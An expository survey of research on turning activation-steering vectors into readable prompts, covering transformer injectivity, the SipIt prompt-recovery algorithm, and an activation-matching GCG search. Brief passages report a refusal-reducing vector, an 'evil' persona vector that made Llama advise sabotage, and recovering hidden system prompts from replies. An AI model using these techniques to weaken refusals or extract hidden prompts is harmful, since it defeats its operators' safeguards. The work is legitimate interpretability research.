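# Turning steering vectors back into readable prompts

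## What it means to invert a steering vector

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it or rewording the prompt. Someone with access to the model's internals adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the numbers the model is computing. This can make the model answer in German, for instance, or keep returning to the subject of weddings. Prompting aims at the same kind of control through words. Inverting a steering vector means finding a text, ideally one a person can read, that makes the unmodified model do what the vector makes it do.

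Whether a text inverts a steering vector depends on how closely the prompted model must match the steered model. A text could make the two match in every activation, only in the words they are likely to produce next, or only in a general behavior, such as answering in German.

### Activations and the steering rule

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives, so every position carries a running sum that starts with the token's own vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer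 Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds to. What a layer writes there persists unless a later layer removes it.

The list of numbers at one layer and one token position is an activation. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. With $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $i$, steering is the replacement

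$$h_i^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_i^{(\ell)} + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and the number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A positive $\alpha$ pushes toward the behavior and a negative one pushes away from it. Since the residual stream is a sum, later layers receive the added term along with everything else.

The rule does not specify at which token positions to add the vector. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, define steering as addition at every position, whereas Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, adds the vector only at the chat-template tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. An inverse must therefore imitate a change along the whole text in the first case, but only at those template tokens in the second.

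### Where the vector comes from

A steering vector can be made from just two prompts. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) run the model on "Love" and on "Hate", record the activations at one layer, and subtract the second set from the first. They then add a multiple of the difference while the model processes another prompt. With this vector added, the model continues "I hate you because" as a declaration of love. When they added a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of completions were about weddings, compared with about 2% without it.

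A single pair also captures whatever else happens to distinguish its two prompts. The more common recipe therefore averages over many examples, a set $D_+$ that shows the behavior and a set $D_-$ that does not:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{y \in D_-} h(y).$$

Akar's "answer in German" vector is a difference-of-means vector. He pairs German questions and answers with their English counterparts and reads the activation at the second-to-last token in each of four middle and later layers.

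Averaging does not make a steering vector unique. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors built from the same datasets with different types of prompt have cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. (The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) So "the vector for sycophancy" may refer to several rather different directions, and a text that inverts one of them may not invert another.

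### Why a text is not a constant shift

Adding a text to the input also changes activations. The text's induced shift is the difference between the activations with and without it, at the token positions both runs share. This shift depends on the input, the layer and the position, whereas steering produces the same shift, $\alpha v$, at every steered position and for every input.

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, that is, to tell users what they want to hear, and measured how much the prompt shifted the model's activations at each token of the reply. The shift was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, and other traits and models behaved similarly. They point out that a prompt amounts to a constant vector only if its shifts lie along one direction and have the same length everywhere, and the shifts they measured varied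 in length. For some instructions, the shifts don't fit a single direction either. Heyman and Vandeputte trained one-direction interventions, whose strength could vary by token, to copy the activations that formatting instructions produce. The error barely fell for several types of instruction.

In an attention head, each token has a query, which the model compares with a key at every available position. The comparison sets weights, and the head returns the weighted average of the values stored at those positions. A new prompt token adds one more key and value, and how much a later token takes from it depends on the later token's own query. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, study how far a steering vector can copy this effect in one attention head at one layer, with the surrounding activations held fixed. Under a technical condition on the head, some displacement of a single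 existing token gives exactly the output that an added prompt token would have given. The displacement is tailored to one later token. It stays exact for other tokens whose queries fall in a particular set, and the bound on the error grows in proportion to the distance from that set. Longer prompts tend to shrink the set. Zhu and Zhu do not claim an equivalence for the whole model.

*Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) reaches a compatible result by a different method. In a standard transformer block, an edit to the block's parameters can replicate the effect of an instruction exactly, but the edit differs from token to token. If $\delta_i$ is the change in attention output that the instruction causes at token $i$, the single vector with the smallest total squared error is the mean, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta_i$. This explains why averaging works for building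 steering vectors, but the mean discards all the variation between tokens. How much performance drops as a result depends on the instruction. Even when the fixed edit included a fitted matrix as well as the mean vector, replacing the instruction with it lowered Gemma 3 1B's score from 97.4% to 92.7% on translating French words and from 79.0% to 47.6% on naming capitals.

The vector's own effect also changes across layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tracks steering vectors trained with reinforcement learning through the later layers. The layer right after the addition receives a nearly uniform shift (cosines of at least 0.8). The alignment then decays, though it stays above 0.3, and rises again in the late layers. Whether a text resembles a vector can therefore depend on whether they are compared at the steering layer or ten layers later.

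### Four grades of inverse

Under the strictest standard, inverting a steering vector means finding a prompt that produces exactly the steered activations at every shared position, from the steering layer onward. Mishra and colleagues prove that, almost surely, no such prompt exists, but they leave open how close a prompt can come.

A weaker standard requires only that the prompted and steered activations be close at chosen layers and positions. Akar sums the squared distance between them over four layers and over the template tokens, which are the same for every prompt, and uses a token search to reduce the sum. Heyman and Vandeputte provide a good reference point for how small the distance should be by measuring how far apart the activations are under different instructions that ask for the same trait. Two wordings of one request do not produce identical activations, so it would be odd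 to require an inverse to match the steered activations more closely than paraphrases match each other.

*Similar output distribution.* At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Two runs match at this grade if those probabilities are nearly the same, whatever happened inside. The usual score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $P$ for the steered model's distribution and $Q$ for the prompted model's,

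$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose the steered model begins its reply with "Ja" with probability 0.8 and "Yes" with probability 0.2, while the prompted model gives each a probability of 0.5. The divergence is $0.8\ln 1.6 + 0.2\ln 0.4 \approx 0.19$. Swapping the two models gives about 0.22, so the order matters. With the steered model first, a text gets the worst score when it makes tokens unlikely that the vector makes likely. The score for a whole reply is the average divergence across its tokens.

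Training a method to give high probability to replies sampled from a target model lowers this divergence in expectation, and Heyman and Vandeputte show that this kind of training can work better than activation matching. With a one-direction intervention, Phi-3-mini followed formatting instructions 62.8% of the time when they trained the intervention on output likelihood and 29.3% when they trained it on activations.

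The loosest grade, *same judged behavior*, requires only that a judge put both outputs in the same category. For German, Akar uses a language-detection library and a check for degenerate repetition. The text has to be compared with the vector's actual results, because the vector also fails on some prompts. Added at the template tokens of Gemma-2-2B, the German vector produced German on 27 of 30 test prompts (90%), and strings from the token search did so on 26 (86.7%). The rates nearly match, but the failures could fall on different prompts, so the two could disagree on as many as seven of the thirty. The judge also ignores everything except the language. If a vector makes answers German and curt, a text that makes them German and chatty still passes.

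Identical activations guarantee the looser matches in output and behavior, because the model computes its output from the last layer's activations. Close activations do not guarantee either match, and although Akar calls the activation match a useful proxy for behavior, he or she warns that a text can come close to the target without producing the behavior. Matching behavior also does not imply close activations, since two quite different internal states can both lead to a reply in German.

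### What cosine and distance measure

Take one position at one layer. The scaled vector $\alpha v$ has length 10. Some text induces a shift of length 12, and the cosine between the two is 0.6. The squared distance between them is

$$10^2 + 12^2 - 2\cdot 10\cdot 12\cdot 0.6 = 100 + 144 - 144 = 100,$$

so the distance is 10. Adding no text at all induces a shift of zero, and the distance from zero to $\alpha v$ is also 10. By distance, the text is worth exactly nothing. Yet a cosine of 0.6 is very hard to get by accident in a space with a thousand or more dimensions, where two random directions are almost perpendicular.

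Splitting the text's shift into two parts resolves the conflict. The part along the vector has length $12 \times 0.6 = 7.2$, out of the 10 required. The part at right angles to the vector has length 9.6, which cancels that gain and leaves the shift as far from the vector as no shift at all. Changing the shift's length but not its direction gives the following.

| Length of the text's shift | Cosine with the vector | Distance to the scaled vector |
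|---|---|---|
| 0 (no text) | undefined | 10 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 8 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 10 |
| 24 | 0.6 | 19.7 |

The last three rows all have a cosine of 0.6, and the cosine would be the same for a shift too small to change the output as for one large enough to ruin it, so a search that maximizes cosine does not select for the right strength. Distance does depend on length, but it counts the whole part of the shift perpendicular to the steering vector as error. Some of that part may be harmless, because any real text has its own topic and wording, which affect the activations whether or not they affect the behavior in question. At a cosine of 0.6, a text's shift is closer to the steering vector than no shift at all only if it is shorter than 12, and even the best possible length, 6, leaves a distance of 8. A search that minimizes distance will therefore favor texts with little content of their own.

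Heyman and Vandeputte found a real case like this example. They measure each method's distance from the shift a prompt produces and divide it by the length of that shift, so an unsteered run has a relative error of 1. Adding a constant vector at a single layer gave an error above 1 at that layer, which is worse than not steering, but the error fell below 1 in later layers. A large error at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the intervention as a whole has failed.

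A cosine is informative only if it compares the shifts from the original activation, not the full activations. If the original activation has length 100 and is orthogonal to a steering vector of length 10, the steered and original activations already have a cosine of 0.995, before any text is added. Distance doesn't have this problem because the original activation cancels in the subtraction.

Squared distance did better than cosine in the one head-to-head test on German. Akar ran the same search on Gemma-2-2B with a cosine target and got German on 40.0% or 53.3% of prompts, depending on the positions read, compared with 86.7% for squared distance. However, the cosine version compared the steering direction with the whole activation, not with the shift the text causes. The result is stronger evidence against that objective than against cosine in general, and it comes from one small model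 and 30 prompts.

### Fluent text and descriptive text

None of these scores measures the text itself, which can be fluent, descriptive, both or neither. It is fluent if a person can read it easily, and descriptive if a person can learn from it what the vector does. "Please answer in German" is both. A German sentence about the train to Bremen is fluent and may well bring a German reply, but it contains no request. A jumble such as "reply Deutsch answer!! german" is descriptive but hardly fluent, and a string of stray syllables and punctuation is neither. If "readable" only means fluent, a readable inverse can leave its reader with no idea what behavior it causes.

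Fluency and descriptive accuracy also require different checks. Another language model can estimate fluency from the text alone. Checking a description requires comparing it with the vector's effect on the model, for example by showing someone only the text and asking them to predict what the steered model will do.

### What a readable inverse is good for

A steering vector's label comes from the data used to make it, so the label is a guess about what the vector does. The cosine similarities between vectors from the same dataset vary, which gives some reason to doubt the label. An inverse that describes the effect would be a better label, because anyone can test it by putting the text in the prompt without the vector and checking whether the model behaves the same way. A fluent inverse that doesn't describe the effect is less useful as a label, but it still shows that ordinary language can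 produce the effect.

The other use of inversion is to find out whether a vector's target can be put into words. Turner and colleagues suspect that sometimes it cannot. They imagine a model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. The model may have the machinery for both eloquence and mathematics, but because its training text never combined them, it correctly treats eloquent mathematical prose as improbable, and there may be no prompt that elicits it. Steering might switch on both at once. If so, some vectors have no inverse even by the loosest standard of judged behavior. The case is hypothetical, and it assumes that a prompt can only elicit combinations the model finds likely. This assumption is its weak point, because models see explicit requests for unusual combinations in training. For any particular vector, finding one readable text that works shows that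 an inverse exists, while a failed search is much weaker evidence that none does, since the search may have missed it.

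## Whether any prompt can match steered activations exactly

An exact inverse is a prompt that produces the same activations as steering at every shared position. A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length, so there are finitely many prompts, and they can produce only finitely many activations. A steered activation has an exact inverse only if it equals one of these. Whether that can happen is closely related to the simpler question of whether two different prompts can ever produce the same activations.

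### Two prompts almost never share an activation

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never end in the same internal state in a transformer. Researchers often assumed that they could, because many of its individual parts lose information. Layer normalization, for example, rescales each activation to a standard size, so a vector and its double come out nearly identical.

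Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, in which each token can draw only on itself and on the tokens before it. Let $\theta$ stand for all of the model's parameters and $r(s;\theta)$ for the final-layer activation at the last token of prompt $s$. Suppose the initial parameters come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian, and gradient descent then trains the model for any finite number of steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

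$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta).$$

Mathematicians call a map with this property injective.

The proof holds two prompts fixed and lets the parameters vary. Define

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2,$$

which is zero exactly when the two prompts collide. Matrix products, softmax, layer normalization and smooth activation functions such as GELU are all real-analytic, meaning that near every point they equal their own Taylor series. Combinations of real-analytic functions are real-analytic too, so $h$ is. Such functions are rigid: if the zeros of one fill any positive volume, it is zero everywhere. So unless $h$ is zero for every setting of the parameters, its zeros form a set of measure zero. A curve on a sheet of paper is a set of this kind. It has no area, and a dart thrown at random has probability zero of hitting it.

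To show that $h$ is not zero everywhere, Nikolaou and colleagues need only one parameter setting that separates the two prompts, which they construct by hand. If the prompts differ at the last token, they switch off the attention and MLP layers, leaving only the token's embedding and a position term. If the prompts differ only at earlier tokens, they set one attention head to copy information from the first mismatch to the last position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the set of parameter settings where at least one pair collides still has measure zero.

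Training doesn't move the parameters into that set, because one step of gradient descent is a smooth map on parameter space that is locally invertible outside a set of measure zero. The step can stretch and bend a region of possible parameters, but it cannot flatten the region onto a set with no volume.

People usually steer at a middle layer, so a result about the final layer isn't quite enough. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, treats each layer separately and finds that either some pair of prompts has identical activations at every parameter setting, or almost every setting gives all prompts different activations. Von Strauss notes that the proof doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision parameter updates, both of which are common in real training runs.

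The experiments are consistent with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collision in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last, against a collision threshold of 0.000001. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations, and again found no collision among more than 343 billion pairs per model. These are tiny samples of all possible prompts, so the general claim rests on the proof.

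### Recovering a prompt from its activations

If no two prompts produce the same activation, someone with the activations could in principle recover the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm for this, SipIt, which takes the activations at every position of one layer. It relies on the activation at position $t$ depending only on the first $t$ tokens.

1. Start at the first position with an empty prefix.
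2. Pick a candidate token, run the model on the prefix followed by the candidate, and compare the resulting activation with the recorded one.
3. If the two match within a small tolerance, append the candidate to the prefix and move to the next position. If not, try another candidate.
4. Continue until the last position.

For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $|\mathcal{V}|$, this takes at most $T|\mathcal{V}|$ checks. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, so a 20-token prompt needs at most about a million checks, whereas trying every 20-token string would take $50{,}257^{20}$. SipIt uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 20-token prompts in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token in 28 seconds on average, compared with 3,890 seconds when it tried candidates in random order.

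SipIt also tolerates some noise. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between the activations that any two candidate tokens would produce at the current position. If the recorded activation is off by less than $\Delta/2$, the correct token's activation is still the nearest one, so SipIt recovers the token. This guarantee matters for steering because a steering vector also displaces the recorded activation.

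Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, approach the same problem through continuous optimization. At each position, they put a free vector in place of the token's embedding and adjust it by gradient descent until the model's final-layer activation matches the recorded one. They then look up the nearest real tokens, test them with a forward pass, and commit to one. On ten-token prompts in GPT-2 Small, their baseline recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly. Doubling the optimization steps and testing up to 10,000 candidates instead of 2,000 raised this to 97.5%. SipIt recovered all of the same 100 prompts and ran 27 to 47 times faster.

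Their errors fall mostly on common words such as "the" and "and", whose embeddings are close together, so a small leftover error is enough to select a neighboring word. With the right tokens, the mismatch between the recomputed and recorded activations stays near zero along the whole prompt. After one wrong token it jumps, and by the end of the sequence it is about ten orders of magnitude larger than with the right tokens. So for activations that came from a text, a person can tell whether the recovered text is exact without seeing the original.

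### Why steering leaves the set that prompts can reach

Mishra and colleagues ask whether some prompt could produce a given steered activation. A map is surjective if every point in its target space is the output of some input. Nikolaou and colleagues summarize *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) as showing that the building blocks of modern networks, analyzed as maps on continuous vectors, are almost always surjective. Composing surjective maps gives another surjective map, so a network that is fed arbitrary vectors can produce almost any output. Text inputs are more limited, because each token must be one of a fixed list of vectors. The activations that text can produce are therefore isolated points, and Mishra and colleagues call the space between them holes.

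They write the steered activation at position $i$ as

$$\tilde r_i = F(\tilde r_{<i}, s_i;\theta) + \alpha v,$$

where $F$ computes the activation from the current token and the (already steered) activations before it. Their theorems compare $\tilde r_i$ with $r'_k$, the ordinary activation of some other prompt at some position $k$.

For a steering vector drawn at random, the probability that a prompt's activation exactly matches the steered one is zero. The proof adds the steering vector $v$ to the function $h$. The new function is real-analytic in the parameters and the vector together, and it is not zero everywhere, since it equals $h$ when $v = 0$. At the first steered token, a counting argument gives the same result. For a fixed model, $\alpha v$ would have to equal one of finitely many differences between activations, which has probability zero for a random vector.

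Real steering vectors come from the model's own activations, so a steered activation could conceivably match a prompt's activation exactly, and in one case it does. Adding the vector "Love" minus "Hate" at strength 1 to the activation for "Hate", at the layer where the vector was computed, gives exactly the activation for "Love". Mishra and colleagues exclude this case by requiring at least two prompts in each of the sets $D_+$ and $D_-$. A difference-of-means vector is a weighted sum of activations, so it is still a real-analytic function of the parameters, and one parameter setting without a collision is again enough to prove that collisions occur for almost no parameter settings. The paper constructs such a setting for each way in which two prompts can differ.

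The construction assumes that the contrast prompts don't all have the same length and that the prompts in a set never all share the same token at any position. Mishra and colleagues say all practical contrast sets meet these conditions, but chat prompts don't, because they share the template tokens around the user's message. Akar reads his German vector at one of those tokens. This gap in the proof looks harmless, at least when the two compared prompts differ at the token being compared. If every contrast prompt ends in the same token, the two averages cancel in the simplified network the proof uses, so the steering vector is zero, but the compared prompts' activations still differ.

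The remaining theorem concerns a vector chosen to cause a collision. The vector is the exact difference, at one position, between the activations of the run being steered and those of another prompt. Adding it makes the activations match at that position, but they almost surely differ at the next one, because the shift needed to imitate the other prompt changes from token to token while the vector stays the same.

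In all three theorems, "almost surely" refers to the random draw of the model's initial parameters (and of the vector, where that is also random), not to a fraction of behaviors or useful vectors. The theorems rule out only a distance of exactly zero, so they are consistent with a prompt whose activations lie a millionth of a unit from the steered ones.

### Tests on three small models

Mishra and colleagues then looked for matching prompts in Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. One of their vectors was a persona vector for "evil", meaning a difference-of-means direction for that character trait. They added it at the middle layer, with strength 2 for Qwen and 1 for Llama and Gemma, which produced garbage at 2. One of their ten test prompts asked how to get ahead quickly in a career. Llama's advice changed from setting clear goals and building a network to ignoring mediocre people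 and sabotaging anyone in the way when the vector was added.

SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations in all three models. Given steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, because no token's activation came near the recorded one. This failure is less informative than it looks, because the first token has nothing before it and each model therefore has exactly one natural activation there per vocabulary entry. Llama-3.2-1B has about 128,000 such points in a space of 2,048 dimensions, so almost any displacement will miss all of them.

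Suppose the sentence "Answer in German." comes before the career question, the model runs without steering, and SipIt receives only the activations at the question's own tokens. SipIt would also fail here at the first token, even though a prompt produced these activations. It searches for a prompt that begins at that token, but the activations depend on the sentence before it. SipIt can therefore fail either because no prompt can produce the activations or because producing them requires extra text in front, and its failure doesn't show which. A readable inverse of a steering vector would most naturally be such extra text.

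When no token matched, Mishra and colleagues took the nearest one at each position and built a prompt from these. In most cases they recovered the original prompt word for word, and the model replied to it as it normally would. For the career question under the persona vector, the reconstruction was exact even when they raised the steering strength. They conclude that steering causes shifts that no other prompt can reproduce.

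The geometry suggests a narrower reading. Let $h$ be the original token's activation and $h'$ that of some other token at the same position. The steered activation $h + \alpha v$ is nearer to $h'$ than to $h$ only if

$$\alpha\, v\cdot(h'-h) > \tfrac12\lVert h'-h\rVert^2,$$

that is, only if the vector carries the activation more than halfway toward the other token. A direction for a character trait has no particular reason to point from one word of a question to a different word. The noise guarantee for SipIt leads to the same place, since any displacement shorter than $\Delta/2$ always returns the original token. So the reconstruction shows that swapping single words of the question does not imitate the vector. It has no bearing on prompts that keep the question and add something.

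In another experiment, Mishra and colleagues did test added text, but with a vector that reduces refusals instead of the persona vector. They placed 1 to 64 demonstrations, each a query paired with a steered reply, before the test query. They measured the distance between the steered activations without demonstrations and the unsteered activations with them, at the tokens of the query and the steered reply. In Llama, 32 to 64 demonstrations changed the model's behavior in the same direction as the vector, but the distance was smallest with no demonstrations and grew as they added more. The distance didn't fall in Qwen, Gemma or a 4-bit version of Llama either, though it rose only slightly.

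This is better evidence, because the added text did change the behavior, and it suggests that the two methods produce similar replies through different internal states. But the distance measure limits what it can show. Sixty-four demonstrations bring in their own topics, wording and format, which add to the distance no matter how far the prefix also moves the activations along the steering vector. Mishra and colleagues don't report that part of the shift separately. The demonstrations also weren't chosen by searching for matching activations. Two further attempts, prefix tuning and an evolutionary prompt search, didn't reproduce the steered activations either.

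### Exact equality is too strict a test

The injectivity theorem implies that "Please answer in German" and "Reply in German, please" almost surely produce different activations. Neither prompt is therefore an exact inverse of the other's activations, although users would be unlikely to care which one they typed.

Comparing outputs instead of activations doesn't help if the match must still be exact. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, sketch an extension of the injectivity proof to next-token probabilities. The only new step is to show that some parameter setting gives two different prompts different probabilities after the final softmax, for instance by making a different token most likely for each. Even two paraphrases then almost surely have different output distributions. Hu and colleagues use this to argue that if a model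 generates replies under a hidden system prompt, no other system prompt fits those replies as well in expectation, so in theory enough replies identify the prompt. The proof covers only replies generated under a prompt, but they also tried their text search on data from a steered model, where it could recover prompts that express the steered trait, though less reliably.

The non-existence theorem for steering therefore shows that steered activations differ from those of every prompt in the same sense that, by injectivity, different prompts' activations differ from each other. Mishra and colleagues use the theorem to warn against treating a steering vector's success as evidence that some prompt could produce the same behavior. They are right that a working vector doesn't prove such a prompt exists, but the lack of an exact activation match doesn't rule one out. In one of their side results,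 Llama-3.2-1B copied a steered reply verbatim when told to, while its activations at those tokens stayed far from the steered ones. They also found that a short suffix can often reproduce steered behavior without matching the activations.

Finite precision also weakens the claim of exactness. Computers store activations with a limited number of bits, so the stored values lie on a grid, where events that have probability zero over continuous values can happen. Von Strauss shows that if $m$ is the smallest distance between the activations of any two prompts in a set, and $d$ is the number of dimensions, then rounding every coordinate to a step smaller than $m/\sqrt d$ cannot make two of those prompts collide. For the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions and a closest pair 0.620 apart, this guarantee requires a step below about 0.0097.

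In Llama-3 and Qwen models, von Strauss saw no collisions at full precision or with 8-bit activations, and a small number, mostly in deeper layers, with 4-bit activations. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits instead of the activations and found none. The collisions von Strauss found would seem impossible from counting alone, since a grid with 16 levels per coordinate and 2,304 coordinates has $2^{9216}$ points, far more than there are prompts of any practical length. Some prompts collide anyway because natural activations are concentrated in a small part of the space. The theory of Mishra and colleagues doesn't cover rounding, so the evidence for steered activations is their test on a 4-bit version of Llama, where the results looked the same.

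### How close a short prompt could come

Mishra and colleagues leave open whether a prompt can come close to a steered activation without matching it, and none of the papers above estimates this. The arithmetic below is not from a published source and only counts how many strings exist.

Take one token position at one layer with $d$ dimensions, and draw a ball of radius $R$ around the unsteered activation, where $R$ is the length of the scaled steering vector. The steered activation lies on the surface of the ball. Suppose the vocabulary has $2^{16}$ tokens, about 65,000. Then there are $2^{16n}$ strings of $n$ tokens, and each string added to the prompt gives one activation at this position. For every point of the ball to lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one of these activations, small balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around them must fill the large ball. Volume grows with the $d$-th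 power of the radius, so

$$2^{16n}\,\varepsilon^d \ge R^d, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \varepsilon \ge R\cdot 2^{-16n/d}.$$

With $d = 2{,}304$, the width of Gemma-2-2B, the bound becomes $R\cdot 2^{-n/144}$, so it halves with every 144 tokens.

| Length of the added string | Smallest possible worst-case distance |
|---|---|
| 0 tokens | $R$ |
| 20 tokens | $0.91R$ |
| 144 tokens | $0.50R$ |
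| 288 tokens | $0.25R$ |
| 480 tokens | $0.10R$ |

Leaving the prompt unchanged gives a distance of $R$, so for the worst target, adding a 20-token string reduces the distance by at most about 9%. Vocabulary size has little effect. Using Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary of about $2^{18}$ tokens lowers the 20-token bound only from $0.91R$ to $0.90R$.

Nearly all targets are almost as hard to match as the worst one. The share of the ball that lies within $0.8R$ of any 20-token string's activation is at most $2^{320}\times 0.8^{2304}$, which is less than $2^{-421}$. A steering vector in a random direction would have essentially no chance of having a short text inverse by this standard, readable or not.

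Difference-of-means vectors average differences between activations that real text produced, so they lie in the region where text tends to move activations rather than pointing in random directions. Von Strauss's 4-bit collisions suggest that this region is small. The $d$ in the formula is the number of dimensions over which the targets can vary. If steering vectors and the shifts that text causes varied over a hypothetical 96 dimensions instead of 2,304, the same count of 20-token strings would allow a distance of $0.1R$. The counting argument can rule out a match for some targets, but it can't guarantee that a match exists, because strings don't spread their activations evenly through the space.

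A close match also loses the uniqueness of exact activations, which identify one prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte trained several steering methods to imitate a prompt at all layers. Even in layers where the resulting activations were close to the prompted ones, the methods' vectors had low similarity to each other. Approximately equal activations can therefore come from quite different vectors, and presumably from quite different texts.

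## Searching for tokens that match steered activations

Counting the possible strings shows a limit on how close text can come to an arbitrary steering vector, but not how close it can come to a particular one, such as the vector for answering in German. The direct way to find out is to search for a string. In a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, Akar does this by adapting greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a standard method for optimizing strings of tokens, to target the activations a steering vector would have produced.

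### How GCG improves a string

Gradient descent takes small steps, which suits a soft prompt because its vectors can take any value. A string of real tokens can't change by a small amount, because each position holds exactly one entry of the vocabulary. Testing every single-token swap is also impractical, since a 20-token string has more than five million of them when the vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens. GCG (Zou et al., 2023) uses gradients to pick the swaps worth testing.

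1. Run the model on the prompt and the current string, and compute the loss, a number that is low when the string has the desired effect.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the token embedding at each position of the string.
3. Use the gradient to estimate, for each position, how much every token in the vocabulary would lower the loss there. Keep the $k$ most promising tokens as that position's shortlist.
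4. Build a batch of candidate strings. For each one, pick a random position and replace its token with a random token from the shortlist.
5. Run the model on every candidate, compute its actual loss, and continue with the best one.

The estimate in step 3 is a linear approximation. Let $E_a$ be the embedding of token $a$, and let $g_i$ be the gradient at position $i$. Replacing $a$ with $b$ moves the embedding by $E_b - E_a$, so the loss changes by roughly

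$$(E_b - E_a)\cdot g_i.$$

Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, the current token sat at $(1, 1)$ and the gradient of the loss was $(2, -1)$. For a token at $(0, 2)$, the predicted change in loss is $-2 - 1 = -3$, which makes it a good candidate. For a token at $(2, 1)$, it is $+2$. These predictions are reliable only for small moves, and swapping tokens can move the embedding a long way. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to make a shortlist, then computes the true loss of every candidate it tests.

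The procedure works with any loss that has a gradient. In *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) used it to look for the prompts behind AI-generated images, with a loss that compares text with an image.

### Steered activations as the target

GCG's original loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to a chosen opening for its reply. Akar keeps the search and replaces this loss, and calls the result ActGCG. For each of four layers $\ell$, the method runs the model on the plain prompt $x$ and adds that layer's scaled vector $\alpha v_\ell$ at every template token between the user's message and the reply. The resulting activations $t_{\ell,p}$, one for each template position $p$, are the target. The search then looks for a suffix $s$, a string at the end of the user's message, that minimizes

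$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{p} \lVert a_{\ell,p}(x \,\|\, s) - t_{\ell,p}\rVert_2^2,$$

where $a_{\ell,p}(x \,\|\, s)$ is the activation of the unsteered model when the suffix follows the prompt.

By default, the suffix has 20 tokens and starts as a row of x's. The search runs for 250 steps. At each step, it shortlists 256 tokens per position, which allows 5,120 different swaps, and tests 512 candidates, at most a tenth of those swaps. A full search tests 128,000 strings.

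The search compares activations at the template tokens rather than in the reply because the reply changes from run to run. Zhu and Zhu provide some evidence that steering at so few positions is enough. They steered only a short span starting at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, steering even a single token often gave much of the control of steering throughout the reply.

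The loss is unweighted, so layers with longer vectors count for more. Akar's description suggests that each layer's target comes from a separate steered run. In that case $t_{\ell,p}$ is the plain activation plus $\alpha v_\ell$, and the loss is the squared distance between the suffix's induced shift and the scaled vector, summed over layers and positions. But then no single steered run would produce all four targets, because a vector added at layer 10 also changes the activations at layer 14. The German vector's 90% success rate comes from steering all four layers at once, so the search may target somewhat different activations from the ones that produced that rate.

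### German replies on 30 prompts

In the main experiment, Akar runs a separate search for each of 30 English test prompts, with a steering strength of 2. On Gemma-2-2B, the suffixes produced a German reply on 26 prompts, compared with 27 for the vector. The other models had higher rates.

| Model | Layers in the loss | Prompts answered in German |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 10, 14, 18, 22 of 26 | 26 of 30 (86.7%) |
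| Qwen3-1.7B | 10, 13, 16, 20 of 28 | 29 of 30 (96.7%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12, 16, 20, 24 of 28 | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 14, 18, 22, 28 of 36 | 29 of 30 (96.7%) |

Akar measured the vector's own success rate only on Gemma-2-2B. For the other three models, the table shows that a search can find strings that cause German replies, but not whether they do so as often as the vector. The sample is also small. With 26 successes in 30 prompts, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 95%, so a difference of one prompt between the vector and the suffixes could easily be chance.

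GCG might find a string that produces German replies without the steered activations, so Akar also ran ordinary GCG on the same prompts, with the target opening "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" ("Here is my answer in German:"). It got German replies on 11 of 30 prompts (36.7%) with Gemma-2-2B and 25 of 30 (83.3%) with Qwen3-1.7B. The activation target is clearly better on Gemma-2-2B and only slightly better on Qwen3-1.7B. However, one fixed sentence is a weak baseline, and Akar notes that trying several German phrases could improve it. The cosine loss described earlier also did worse on Gemma-2-2B, at 40.0% or 53.3%.

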